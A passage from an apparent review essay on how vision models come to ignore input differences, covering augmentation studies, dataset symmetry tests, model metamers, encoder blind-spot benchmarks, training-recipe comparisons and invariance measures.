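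| Overlay | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, standard augmentations | Overlay, viewmaker | Overlay, standard augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digits | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| Letters | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

On photographs without overlays, the standard augmentations did slightly better (86.2% against 84.5%), so the viewmaker isn't a better augmentation in general. Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a simple linear model. Under certain conditions, adding noise to a feature that the model has partly learned makes the next training step learn the other features better, on average.

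In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion using networks built to be exactly invariant to mirroring. If random flips helped only by teaching invariance, these networks should do as well without flips as ordinary networks do with them. But on small and medium training sets, an ordinary network trained with flips was more accurate, and the invariant ones caught up only as the data grew. The group attributes the difference to the randomness that augmentation adds to training.

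Augmentation may still install some invariance. The argument about white photographs rules out only exact invariance to unlimited brightening. Real recipes make limited changes, and a representation can be nearly constant over a limited range. In the overlay experiment, 94.3% accuracy on digits shows that the encoder kept information that the viewmaker often destroyed, so it would have been wrong to predict from the scribbles that the encoder would discard the digits. But Tamkin and colleagues do not report how far the representation moved when a digit changed, and a classifier can read a digit even if changing it moves the representation only a little.

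Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, measured both invariance and accuracy in DINOv2 models that they trained in several ways on the same data. The original recipe flips, blurs and changes the colours of each copy of a photograph independently. The "shared" version crops each copy differently but applies the same other alterations to all of them. This still gives the encoder more varied pictures, but no longer rewards it for ignoring those alterations.

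The average similarity between altered copies of an image fell from 0.69 with the original recipe to 0.64 with the shared one, and to 0.56 with plain cropping alone. So matching differently altered copies did teach the model some invariance, but it contributed little to accuracy. On ImageNet, the shared recipe scored 1.3 points below the original when the model was trained on ImageNet, and only 0.4 points below when it was trained on 142 million images. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by acting as extra data.

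Their results on traffic signs also show that predicting a recipe's effects from its steps can be unreliable. Removing colour changes, flips and blurring lowered the encoder's accuracy from 80.3% to 76.3%, even though colours and the direction of arrows matter on signs. Removing random resizing as well raised it to 85.1%.

Tamkin and colleagues are probably right that invariance isn't the main reason augmentation works. But an auditor wants to know what a model ignores, and an invariance can cause harm even if it was only a side effect.

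### Testing a dataset before training

If the data determine how much information is lost by flipping images, a developer can look for that loss before training the model. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell original photographs from their mirror images. If a photograph and its mirror image were always equally likely to occur, no network could exceed 50% accuracy. Higher accuracy shows that flipping discards information.

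On Instagram photographs of people, the network was right 92% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from JPEG compression traces near the edges of the pictures. Accuracy fell to 80% with random crops instead of resizing, and it was 74% on photographs without text. The remaining cues included shirt collars, which usually button on a consistent side, and watches, which people typically wear on the left wrist. The text-free network scored only 55% on a more general collection from Flickr, so the size of the signal depends heavily on the collection.

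A high score can also come from how the camera processes the image. Lin and colleagues show that an image-processing step J preserves the symmetry of a collection if mirroring before the step gives the same result as mirroring after it, so that J(t(x)) = t(J(x)). JPEG compression and demosaicing (the step that reconstructs full colour from a camera sensor) can both violate this. Random cropping removes the resulting signal if only one of them is present, but not if both are. A developer should therefore check which parts of the picture the network relies on before giving up flips.

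A low score doesn't prove that flipping is safe either. Lin and colleagues point out that mirroring turns a left hand into a right one but leaves a collection of hands looking much the same, because both are about equally common. Similarly, in a collection of mammograms with as many left breasts as right ones, the test would score close to 50%, yet flipping would still ruin a classifier meant to tell left from right.

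Running the test separately within each class solves this. Among films of left breasts, the originals point one way and the mirrored films the other, so the test would flag the flips. Among films from one camera view, both directions are common with or without mirroring, so it wouldn't. Yi and colleagues found the same pattern, with flips badly damaging the left-right network but not the one for camera views. In general, if each image and its mirror image are equally likely within every class, random flips leave the joint distribution of images and labels unchanged and can't teach the model anything false. If they aren't equally likely, the flips may still be harmless. Lettering on a shirt, for example, shows whether a photo has been mirrored but doesn't help to identify a dog.

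Hofgard and colleagues apply the same kind of test to rotations. They split a dataset in half, rotate every example in one half at random, and train a small network to tell the halves apart. An accuracy of 50% means the data have no preferred orientation. With quarter turns, a quarter of the "rotated" half stays as it was, so even a perfect classifier must guess on some images and can reach only 87.5%. On handwritten digits, the network reached 86.9%.

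On three-dimensional data, the test scored 98.3% on QM9 and 89.7% on QM7b, two collections of small molecules, and 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes such as furniture. The maximum score for such data is 100%. OC20, which contains molecules on catalyst surfaces, was also strongly aligned, but alignment in rMD17, a set of molecular simulations, varied widely between molecules. Alignment sometimes comes from the software used to make the data. The program that generated the QM9 structures, for example, has options that align molecules by default.

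### When augmentation helps and hurts in linear regression

A molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way it faces, so rotating the molecule doesn't change the label. Hofgard and colleagues use linear regression to show that augmentation can do harm even when it leaves the label unchanged.

Each of n examples has d features, x, and an answer y = xᵀβ + ε, where β contains the true weights and ε is noise with variance σ². Rotation leaves d₀ of the features unchanged and scrambles the rest. The true weights use only the unchanged features, so rotating an example never changes the right answer.

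With unlimited augmentation, the model is trained on every example in every orientation, always with the same answer. The scrambled features then don't help predict the answer, so the model gives them zero weight. Augmentation therefore has the same effect as deleting d − d₀ features before fitting.

If there are more examples than features (strictly, if n > d + 1), deleting them always helps. The expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, falls from

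σ²d / (n − d − 1) to σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1).

Both models are right on average, but the augmented one has fewer weights to estimate from the same noisy examples. With 1,000 examples and 400 features, of which 150 are unchanged by rotation, augmentation reduces the error from 0.67σ² to 0.18σ². This is true even if orientation is strongly correlated with the useful features.

The result can reverse if there are more features than examples, as is roughly the case in large neural networks. Many different weights then fit the examples perfectly, and the fitting method selects the smallest. Suppose the data contain a few strong patterns, each combining an unchanged feature with a scrambled one in equal parts, and all other variation is faint. Orientation is then a good stand-in for the features that matter. If there are fewer such patterns than examples, both models can use them to get the right answer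 on average, so deleting the scrambled features no longer improves accuracy in that respect.

But deletion still has a drawback. A model that fits every example exactly also fits the noise, by giving weight to the many faint features. The fewer faint features there are, the more the noise distorts predictions on new examples. For 100 examples and 20 strong patterns, the formulas of Hofgard and colleagues give an error of about 0.58σ² with the same 400 features as before (no augmentation) and 2.25σ² with the 150 left after augmentation.

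When orientation is unrelated to the useful features, augmentation also helps by stopping the model from spreading weight over irrelevant features. Whether this benefit outweighs the drawback depends on the strength of the signal and the noise.

The real datasets fit this theory only in part. Hofgard and colleagues trained networks with and without random rotations and tested them on data in the original orientation:

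| Dataset | Measure | Without rotations | With rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy, % | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| ModelNet40 | Accuracy, % | 78.1 | 62.0 |
| QM7b, dipole moment | Error, thousandths of an atomic unit | 100 | 52 |
| QM9, dipole moment | Error, thousandths of a debye | 275 | 245 |

All four datasets are strongly aligned, but training with rotations hurt performance on the first two and improved it on the molecules. A second test explains some of the difference. Hofgard and colleagues tried to predict the label from orientation alone, then repeated the attempt after randomly rotating the data. On ModelNet40, orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% after rotation. On QM9, it reduced the error by only a few percent. When they turned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole moment lay along one axis, orientation became highly informative, and a network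 trained without rotations beat one that respected rotation by design.

This explains why rotations don't hurt on QM9, but not why they help. One suggestion is that small groups of atoms recur in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned. The alignment test scored only 65.9% on such groups in QM9, which supports the idea without proving it.

### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions about what happens when a developer changes only the augmentations or only the data. Colour is a convenient example:

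| Experiment | If augmentations decide | If the data and the task decide |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the photographs and add colour changes | The model responds much less to colour | Little changes if the photographs already showed each class in many colours |
| Keep the augmentations and use photographs in which colour identifies the class | The model still ignores colour | The model starts to use colour |

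The evidence on the first experiment is mixed. Bouchacourt and colleagues found small effects from crops and flips in supervised networks, while Ramos and colleagues found large ones when they added colour changes, greying and blurring to a caption-trained encoder. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, held the data fixed and trained networks with increasing amounts of random noise in the images. The representations of clean images shifted so regularly that a linear model could predict from them how much noise a network had been trained with. In a related experiment with noisy patches, weak augmentation changed the representations about as much as a new random seed, and strong augmentation changed them more. So augmentation changes representations systematically, but this doesn't by itself show that the model ignores more.

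On the second experiment, the results of Speicher and colleagues favour the data, at least for supervised networks. The arithmetic of the red and yellow cars also favours the data. A contrastive encoder never receives the labels, so giving the same photographs a new task can't change what it ignores; only different photographs or a different training recipe can.

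## The case that only tests of the finished model can show it

The third view is that an auditor has to search the finished model for inputs it wrongly treats as the same. The training recipe and dataset don't show everything the trained network ignores. For example, neither would have shown that SigLIP keeps less information about JPEG compression than similar encoders, or which classes weight decay would harm. The search has to discover which changes the model ignores, whereas other tests start with a change named in advance, such as mirroring.

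Every image classifier treats some different inputs alike. A standard one takes a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and turns it into perhaps 1,000 class scores. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. If an input has d numbers and the output responds to r independent directions of small change, small changes in the other d − r directions have almost no effect. Here r can't exceed 1,000, so at least 149,528 such directions remain. Many of these changes may be harmless, like faint noise, but an auditor needs to know whether any combination of them changes what the picture shows.

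### Changing the picture and keeping the scores

Jacobsen and colleagues, who moved points between two spheres without changing a network's prediction, did something similar with photographs. They built a classifier that turns the d numbers of an image into d outputs, from which it can reconstruct the image exactly, whereas an ordinary network discards some of the information. The first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, and the classifier doesn't use the rest to choose a class.

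The search runs two photographs through the network, joins the class scores of the first to the unused numbers of the second, and runs the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image has exactly the first photograph's 1,000 scores but looks like the second. Jacobsen and colleagues could attach almost any content to any set of scores this way. The classifier was otherwise ordinary, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50.

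The network still held the information missing from its class scores. On handwritten digits, a second classifier trained only on the unused numbers was more accurate than the original one. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards class scores for predicting the training labels. Once the scores do that, nothing rewards the network for using further evidence.

To show this, they gave digits an easy cue. In one version, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. At test time they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. They also tried a new loss, in which a second classifier tries to read the label from the unused numbers and the network learns to prevent it. That pushes information about the label into the scores. The figures are error rates:

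| Network and loss | Pixel removed, % | Textures shuffled, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard loss | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Reversible network, standard loss | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Reversible network, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

With the cues present, all of these networks made almost no errors. An auditor who knew about the pixel could have predicted the failure from the data, so the result partly supports the second view. But one pixel is easy to overlook in a dataset, and a test on digits without it immediately reveals the problem. The new loss reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Jacobsen and colleagues repeated the swap on ordinary digits after training with the new loss, only the style of the digit changed.

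Few deployed networks can run backwards, so for an ordinary ResNet-152 the group instead adjusted one image's pixels until its scores approximately matched another's, and found the same failure. A more serious weakness is that the swapped images combine scores and unused numbers that may never occur together in a real photograph. The search proves that the network ignores the difference in those images, but such images may never turn up unless somebody makes them on purpose.

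Jacobsen and colleagues also point out that the same failure can be described as too much invariance or too much sensitivity, depending only on the reference image. Suppose a network gives an image of a dog exactly the same scores as a photograph of a cat. If we compare the image with the cat photograph, the network is too invariant, because it gives different subjects the same scores. If we compare it with an ordinary photograph of the same dog, the network is too sensitive, because its scores change even though the subject is the same. An auditor who starts from dog photographs and makes only tiny alterations may never reach the image, while one who starts from the cat photograph and alters it with the scores held fixed can find it.

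### Metamers

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that people see as the same colour, because human colour vision relies on three types of sensor. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a reference input at a chosen layer of a network.

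To make one, a researcher records the activations a that a photograph produces at that layer. The search begins with an image of random noise, which produces activations a′, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce

‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

the mismatch relative to the size of the original activations. When the mismatch is small enough, people try to say what the new image shows. If they can't, the layer treats as alike two images that people find quite different.

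Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this method to both vision and hearing in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the study covered more than a dozen image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, and people sorted the metamers into 16 kinds of object. People could still recognise metamers from early layers to some extent, but those from deep layers resembled noise, and accuracy fell close to chance (6.25%). People's accuracy also collapsed on metamers from two hearing models, in a task with 793 possible words. Several changes to training made the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, helped most, but none of the changes closed the gap between people and the models.

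Other networks have trouble with these images too. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, report that in most of their earlier experiments other networks recognised fewer than 20% of metamers made from late layers. All the networks were trained on ImageNet. If the data alone determined what a network ignores, these networks should ignore the same things and usually recognise each other's metamers. The result therefore counts against the data as a complete explanation. It is weaker evidence against the view that augmentations determine what a network ignores, since the networks' training recipes may have differed.

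Lukas and colleagues then looked for images that several networks treat like the original. They adjusted an image for a few steps to suit one network, then for a few steps to suit the next, cycling through them all. An image that suits four networks should depend less on the quirks of any one. This worked with convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns. Networks not used in the search recognised an average of 42% of the late-layer metamers, although the figure varied widely between them. Transformers, which relate distant patches of an image directly, gave unrecognisable metamers even in combination. Combining adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that other networks still recognised poorly.

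The judgments here came from networks, and Lukas and colleagues note that small changes can make networks misclassify an image that people still recognise easily. The method is also better suited to studying what networks share than to auditing one of them, because an auditor wants to find the quirks of the model in use, and combining networks filters those out.

Architecture also appears to affect which differences a model ignores. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted each of 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families to predict activity in two visual areas of people's brains. They made 9,000 metamers, each designed to preserve the predictions of every model in one family, and tested them on all the families. On their scale, an error of 0 means the predicted brain activity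 didn't change, and 1 means it changed as much as it does between two unrelated images. The average error was 0.087 in the family a metamer was designed for and 0.413 in other families.

Some of that gap is expected, because each metamer was optimised on the family that then did best. But the pattern of errors between different families was highly consistent across sets of photographs, and families differed in how well their metamers worked for other families. One family's metamers could also work well for a second family even if the second family's metamers worked less well for the first. These results concern models fitted to brain activity, so they don't show which objects the underlying classifiers would confuse.

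Xu and colleagues extended the search to graph neural networks, which classify items using both the features of each item and the links between items. They kept the links fixed, replaced the features with random ones, and optimised these until the first layer's activations matched those produced by the original features. With one standard network on the Cora dataset, the new features were only 11.4% similar to the originals, yet 96.4% of items kept their predicted class. On PubMed, the features were 22.2% similar and 99.9% of items kept their predicted class.

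When Xu and colleagues altered the links instead, the best matches they found had almost the same links as the original, and only about 80% of the items kept their class. They conclude that metamers of this kind do not exist for the two networks they tested. That goes further than the evidence, since their search may have missed them. In the feature experiment, no person judged whether the new features still described the same class of item, and a low similarity score doesn't prove that the right answer changed. The experiment therefore shows strong invariance but doesn't establish how much of it is excessive.

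### Searching without gradients

The metamer searches above need a network's internal activations and its gradients, which show how to change each pixel to improve the match. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need gradients. The method also looks for images as different as possible from a reference, whereas a metamer search only tries to match the activations.

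The target is one unit of a network, such as the output for "cup", and the reference is an image that strongly excites that unit. An image generator trained on natural pictures turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search generates a batch of pictures and scores each one on its distance from the reference and on how well it preserves the unit's response. An evolutionary algorithm then uses the best lists to propose the next batch. Researchers can measure distance in pixels or in the activations of a deeper layer. If they use pixels, the only thing they need from the network is the unit's response to each picture.

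Tausani and colleagues ran the search for 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The images it found differed more from the reference, pixel by pixel, than two ImageNet photographs typically differ from each other. They also differed more than rotated, shifted or rescaled versions of the reference, yet they changed the unit's activation less than the most extreme of those versions did. A tester who tried only these standard transformations would have missed the changes that the network tolerated best.

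The kind of change depended on where the search measured distance. When it measured distance in pixels, it mostly changed brightness and contrast. When it measured distance in a middle layer, it mostly changed texture and colour, and with a deep layer it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. Ignoring viewpoint is useful in a cup detector, but it would be a flaw in a system that has to determine which way the handle points.

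The group then asked 25 people to sort pictures into 12 categories. People recognised the images that most excite each unit of the adversarially trained network about as accurately as natural photographs. They recognised the images that the invariance search found for that network less well when the search measured distance in deeper layers. For the standard network, recognition improved with depth. The advantage of adversarial training therefore shrank in deeper layers, which the images that most excite each unit did not reveal.

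These pictures are only loosely "invariant", because they lowered the unit's response by 34% on average. The search also preserves only one output, so it could count a picture as a success even though the network's answer changed. This would happen if the score for "cup" stayed the same but the score for "bowl" rose above it.

### Whether an unrecognisable metamer means anything

One objection to metamers is that their strange appearance comes from the optimiser. The search starts with noise and stops when the activations match. A vast number of images may match, so the one it finds may look like noise because the search began there. Experiments give this objection some support. Tausani and colleagues found that their generator kept the pictures close to natural ones even for a standard network, without the fine patterns that usually appear in images optimised for such networks. Lukas and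 colleagues obtained recognisable pictures from late layers by changing the search method. So a metamer's appearance doesn't reliably show everything the layer has kept.

But the optimiser can't create an invariance that the network lacks. If a photograph of a dog and a patch of noise produce the same activations at some layer, every later layer will treat them the same, however the researcher found the noise. The match has to be close, because even a small mismatch might carry enough information for later layers to tell the images apart. It helps to compare the mismatch with the usual difference between unrelated images, as Ono and colleagues do.

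A closely matched metamer that nobody can recognise proves that the layer can't separate it from the original image. If the metamer is recognisable, it proves little, because the generator may have made it look natural, and a different search might have found a match that nobody could recognise.

The objection does weaken the inference from "this network treats noise as a dog" to "this network will make mistakes in use". Customers rarely submit optimised noise, although attackers might. An auditor worried about ordinary use needs metamers that could plausibly occur, preferably ones that differ in a way a person can name.

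People aren't a perfect standard either, because they have metamers of their own. Kamao and colleagues measured some of these directly by altering a photograph along directions taken from a network and adjusting each alteration according to whether a participant could still tell the result from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to those based on its late layers. Such results help in building a model that sees as people do. But some tasks depend on differences people can't see, such as identifying which camera took a picture, and a panel of human judges would pass a model that ignored those differences.

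### Pairs of photographs that an encoder confuses

Searching existing photographs avoids the problem of optimised noise. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for pairs of images that CLIP represents as nearly identical but another encoder represents as different. CLIP mattered because most openly available systems that answer questions about images used it as their encoder.

The researchers searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. They examined the pairs by eye, worked out what differed, and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The final test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

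People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and in late 2023 every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. Scores below guessing are a sign of invariance because, as in the mirroring test, a model that gives the same answer to both images can't get the pair right.

The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type encoders on 15 pairs of each type. Making the encoders larger or training them on more data helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. On orientation, the best encoder got 4 of the 15 pairs right, and one with five billion parameters got 2, though a difference of one or two pairs means little in so small a sample. CLIP's own score is low partly because the researchers chose pairs that CLIP confused. The version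 of CLIP used in that search got 19.3% of all the pairs right and the best of the other encoders got 39.3%, so some of these blind spots are mainly specific to that version.

Do the encoder's blind spots cause the wrong answers? Types of question that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for two systems built on it, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But a correlation over nine types could arise simply because some types are harder for any model. Changing the encoder is a better test. The researchers retrained LLaVA with features from DINOv2 mixed in, either by averaging them with CLIP's or by giving the language model both sets in alternation:

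| System | Image features | Pairs correct, % | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | CLIP, higher resolution | 6.0 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA | 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2, averaged | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | CLIP and DINOv2, alternating | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, higher resolution | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP and DINOv2, alternating | 28.0 | 82.7 |

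Adding DINOv2 clearly helped the older system, so the choice of encoder matters. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the test was built only from pairs that DINOv2 separates. The table also contains evidence that the encoder is only part of the problem. LLaVA-1.5 also used CLIP, at the same resolution, and got 24.7% of the pairs right, compared with 6.0% for LLaVA. That improvement is larger than any that came from adding DINOv2. Two images with a similarity of 0.95 still have different CLIP embeddings, so some of the information must have been present in CLIP's representation, and LLaVA failed to use it.

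The search also misses any difference that both encoders ignore, because it keeps only pairs that DINOv2 separates. For example, DINOv2's training includes mirror flips, and if it represents a photograph and its mirror image as similar, the search will reject that pair even if CLIP confuses them. The questions about which way a dog faces came from pairs of photographs that also differed in other ways, or that DINOv2 happened to separate. An auditor can reduce this problem by using several reference encoders with different training recipes, but the search will still miss any difference that all of them ignore.

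Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still struggle with simple visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 image questions that people find easy, reports consistent weaknesses in models that handle both images and text. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images, grouped in families of four related prompts. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and closely related prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

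Those errors may not come from the image encoder. A model can miscount mugs because resizing blurred the steam, because the encoder dropped it, or because the language model misused what the encoder supplied. Kelly and colleagues measured answers, which can't separate these causes. Their results suggest that complete blindness to the relevant detail is uncommon in the best models. The top five succeeded at least once in every family of prompts, whereas a model without access to that detail should fail repeatedly, apart from lucky guesses. However, the prompts within a family differ, so a model could still be blind to the detail that one of them requires.

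### Comparing models trained in two ways

The searches so far start with one model and look for a difference it ignores. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead compares two training recipes to find features that matter to models trained with one recipe but not the other, without anyone having to guess the features beforehand.

The method works from the training examples. The researchers train many models with each recipe on random subsets S′ of the training data. For a given test image x, they then fit a simple formula that predicts how well a model will do on x from which examples were in its subset:

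f(x, S′) ≈ θₓ · 1_S′.

Here 1_S′ is a list with a 1 for each training example in the subset and a 0 for each one left out. The weights θₓ measure how much each training example affects the result on x. For example, if models recognise a spider by its web, training pictures with webs should strongly influence the results on test pictures with webs.

Each test image now has one list of weights for each recipe. Shah and colleagues scale the lists to the same length and subtract from the first the part that points in the same direction as the second. The remainder reflects training examples that matter only under the first recipe. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the main patterns in these remainders and the test images that show each pattern most strongly. A person looks at those images and guesses what feature they share. The last step is to test the guess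 by adding that feature to other images and measuring how each set of models responds.

The group used this to compare networks trained with and without random crops and mirror flips on 17 classes of animal. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, but it also had a side effect that isn't listed in any training recipe. Laying a faint spider-web pattern over images raised confidence in "spider" by 13% on average in the networks trained with augmentation (the paper gives 11% and 15% elsewhere), and by 1% in the others. Yellow polka dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14% with augmentation and 2% without it.

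Strictly, these are added sensitivities rather than invariances. The networks respond to a web when they shouldn't, and the experiment doesn't measure whether they also ignore the absence of a spider. In hindsight, the side effect makes sense, because a random crop of a spider picture may contain only web, just as a crop of an academic gown may contain only the mortarboard. An auditor who knew both the recipe and the photographs might have predicted it, but only by thinking of webs among everything else that appears near 17 kinds of animal. The comparison revealed the webs without anyone having to think of them first.

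The same method can reveal a lost sensitivity. Shah and colleagues trained networks to tell land birds from water birds, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ImageNet. Adding a small yellow square raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% in the networks trained from scratch, but lowered it slightly in the pretrained ones. Pretraining had removed an unwanted reliance on yellow but added one on human faces. Faces in the background raised the pretrained networks' confidence in "landbird" by up to 4% and had little effect on the networks trained from scratch.

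A third comparison is harder to explain on the other two views. Its networks were trained on the same photographs with the same labels, and differed only in learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, and batch size, the number of images used to calculate each adjustment. Adding a small pattern of high-contrast rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7% in networks trained with a low learning rate and large batches, and by 2% in those trained with a high rate and small batches. Neither a list of augmentations nor an inspection of the dataset would have revealed this difference.

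All this requires the training data and enough computing power to train many models, though Shah and colleagues got similar results with a tenth as many. An outside auditor of a commercial model will usually have neither. The method also averages over many models trained with each recipe, because two models trained the same way can still differ. This makes it good at finding the effects of a recipe, but it will miss a blind spot that exists only in the copy a company has released.

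## Measuring a known invariance and whether it holds on unfamiliar data

Testing a change named in advance, such as rotation, is much easier than searching for unknown changes, but the result depends on which images the tester uses. Augmentation may teach a network to ignore rotation in any picture, or only in pictures like those it trained on. An auditor who finds rotations in the training recipe can expect the network to ignore them everywhere in the first case, but in the second the recipe is a poor guide to how the network will treat other pictures. To find out which is true, the auditor needs a measure of invariance that can be compared across datasets and layers.

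### Change relative to ordinary variation

Rotating a picture might change one unit of a network (one of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) by 2. That change is small if the unit normally ranges over hundreds, but large if it ranges over 3. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides how much a unit varies across transformations of one input by how much it varies across different inputs, and calls the ratio normalised variance.

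Take a unit that gives these values for two images under two rotations:

| | First rotation | Second rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 | 6 |
| Image B | 14 | 16 |

Image A's values average 5 and each differs from that average by 1, so their variance is 1. Image B's variance is also 1. Under the first rotation, the two images' values are 4 and 14. They average 9 and each differs from that average by 5, so their variance is 25. The variance under the second rotation is also 25. The normalised variance is 1/25 = 0.04.

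A ratio of 0 means that the unit is exactly invariant on the images tested. A ratio of 1 means that rotating an image changes the unit's output as much as switching to another image does. Quiroga and colleagues call anything below 1 approximately invariant, but say there is no proper theory for interpreting the values in between. A unit that never responds to anything gives 0/0, which they set to 1 by convention. In a dataset of centred objects, a unit that takes its input from the edge of the picture may receive only black pixels, and respond only when an object is shifted to the edge. Its ratio is then infinite.

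The ratio also depends on the choice of images. Adding a third image for which the unit outputs 104 and 106 brings the ratio below 0.001, although the unit responds to rotation exactly as before. So the score describes a model together with a set of images. Quiroga and colleagues found that a network's internal invariance hardly changed when they retrained it from a new random start, but did change with the dataset and the transformation.

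Kvinge and colleagues extend the idea from single units to whole layers and to the final answer. For each image, they average the representations of all its rotated copies and measure how far each copy's representation is from that average. They divide this distance by the typical distance between the representations of different images. Without this division, doubling every number in the representation and halving the readout weights would double the measured change without changing any answer. For the final answer, they measure how far the class probabilities for each rotated copy diverge from their average.

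Their measure also tests equivariance, which is whether a layer's internal maps rotate with the picture, by rotating the maps before comparing them. Networks trained on rotated digits became more invariant in their last layer and in their answers, but after a small jump at the start of training, no layer became more equivariant. So the invariance seems to arise near the end of the network rather than from layers that track the rotation step by step.

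The choice of distance measure can change which network ranks as more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary networks trained with rotations to networks with rotation built into their design. Both kinds were more than 98% accurate. The networks with built-in rotation had more invariant representations when measured by straight-line distance, but the ordinary networks did when measured by cosine similarity. One explanation they offer is that the ordinary networks spread different images further apart, which increases the measure's denominator. A report should give the numerator and denominator as well as the ratio, because the ratio alone would hide this effect.

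Neither measure of invariance shows whether a representation has lost information or only rearranged it. If rotating a picture makes two units swap values, both values change but no information is lost. *SEIS* separates these cases by finding pairs of patterns that rise and fall together across many images, with one pattern in the original picture's representation and the other in the altered picture's. Its equivariance score is the average strength of these correlations, so it is high if a linear formula can recover the original information. Its invariance score also requires the two patterns in each pair to involve the same features. A higher invariance score means more invariance, the reverse of normalised variance.

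In a check with known answers, an unchanged representation scored near 1 on both invariance and equivariance. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the representation left equivariance above 0.85 but sharply reduced invariance, and random data scored near 0 on both. In the earlier comparison of classifiers trained with and without affine changes, augmentation raised invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. The augmented network therefore responded more consistently to these changes without losing more of the spatial information that linear formulas can recover. The test used familiar kinds of photograph and the same changes as in training, so it can't show whether the invariance holds for unfamiliar kinds of photograph or other changes.

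### From rotated digits to rotated clothing

Lyle and colleagues trained simple fully connected networks on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. During training, they measured how much the networks' predictions varied across the four rotations of an image. This variance fell on new digits, as intended, but rose on pictures of clothing, where it also differed much more between networks trained from different random starts. This suggests that training on digits determined how the networks treated rotated digits, but that their treatment of rotated clothing depended partly on the random start.

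The training objective permits this because a low average error doesn't require invariance. Lyle and colleagues prove an exception for linear models. If the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and the training inputs vary in every direction, the best linear model under full augmentation is exactly invariant on all inputs. A linear model has one weight for each pixel, so unlike a deep network, it can't treat digits one way and clothing another.

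In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) studied how such networks recognise rotated digits. They compared three kinds of small five-layer network. The first had rotation invariance built in, because it reused the same weights for every orientation and pooled the results. The second relied on augmentation alone. The third combined augmentation with a penalty for any change in the network's raw class scores when the digit was rotated.

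They turned the saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an answer, back to the same orientation and then compared them. A similarity of 1 means the network relied on the same parts of the digit whichever way up it was.

| Network | Accuracy, % | Change in class scores | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation built in | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation alone | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
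| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

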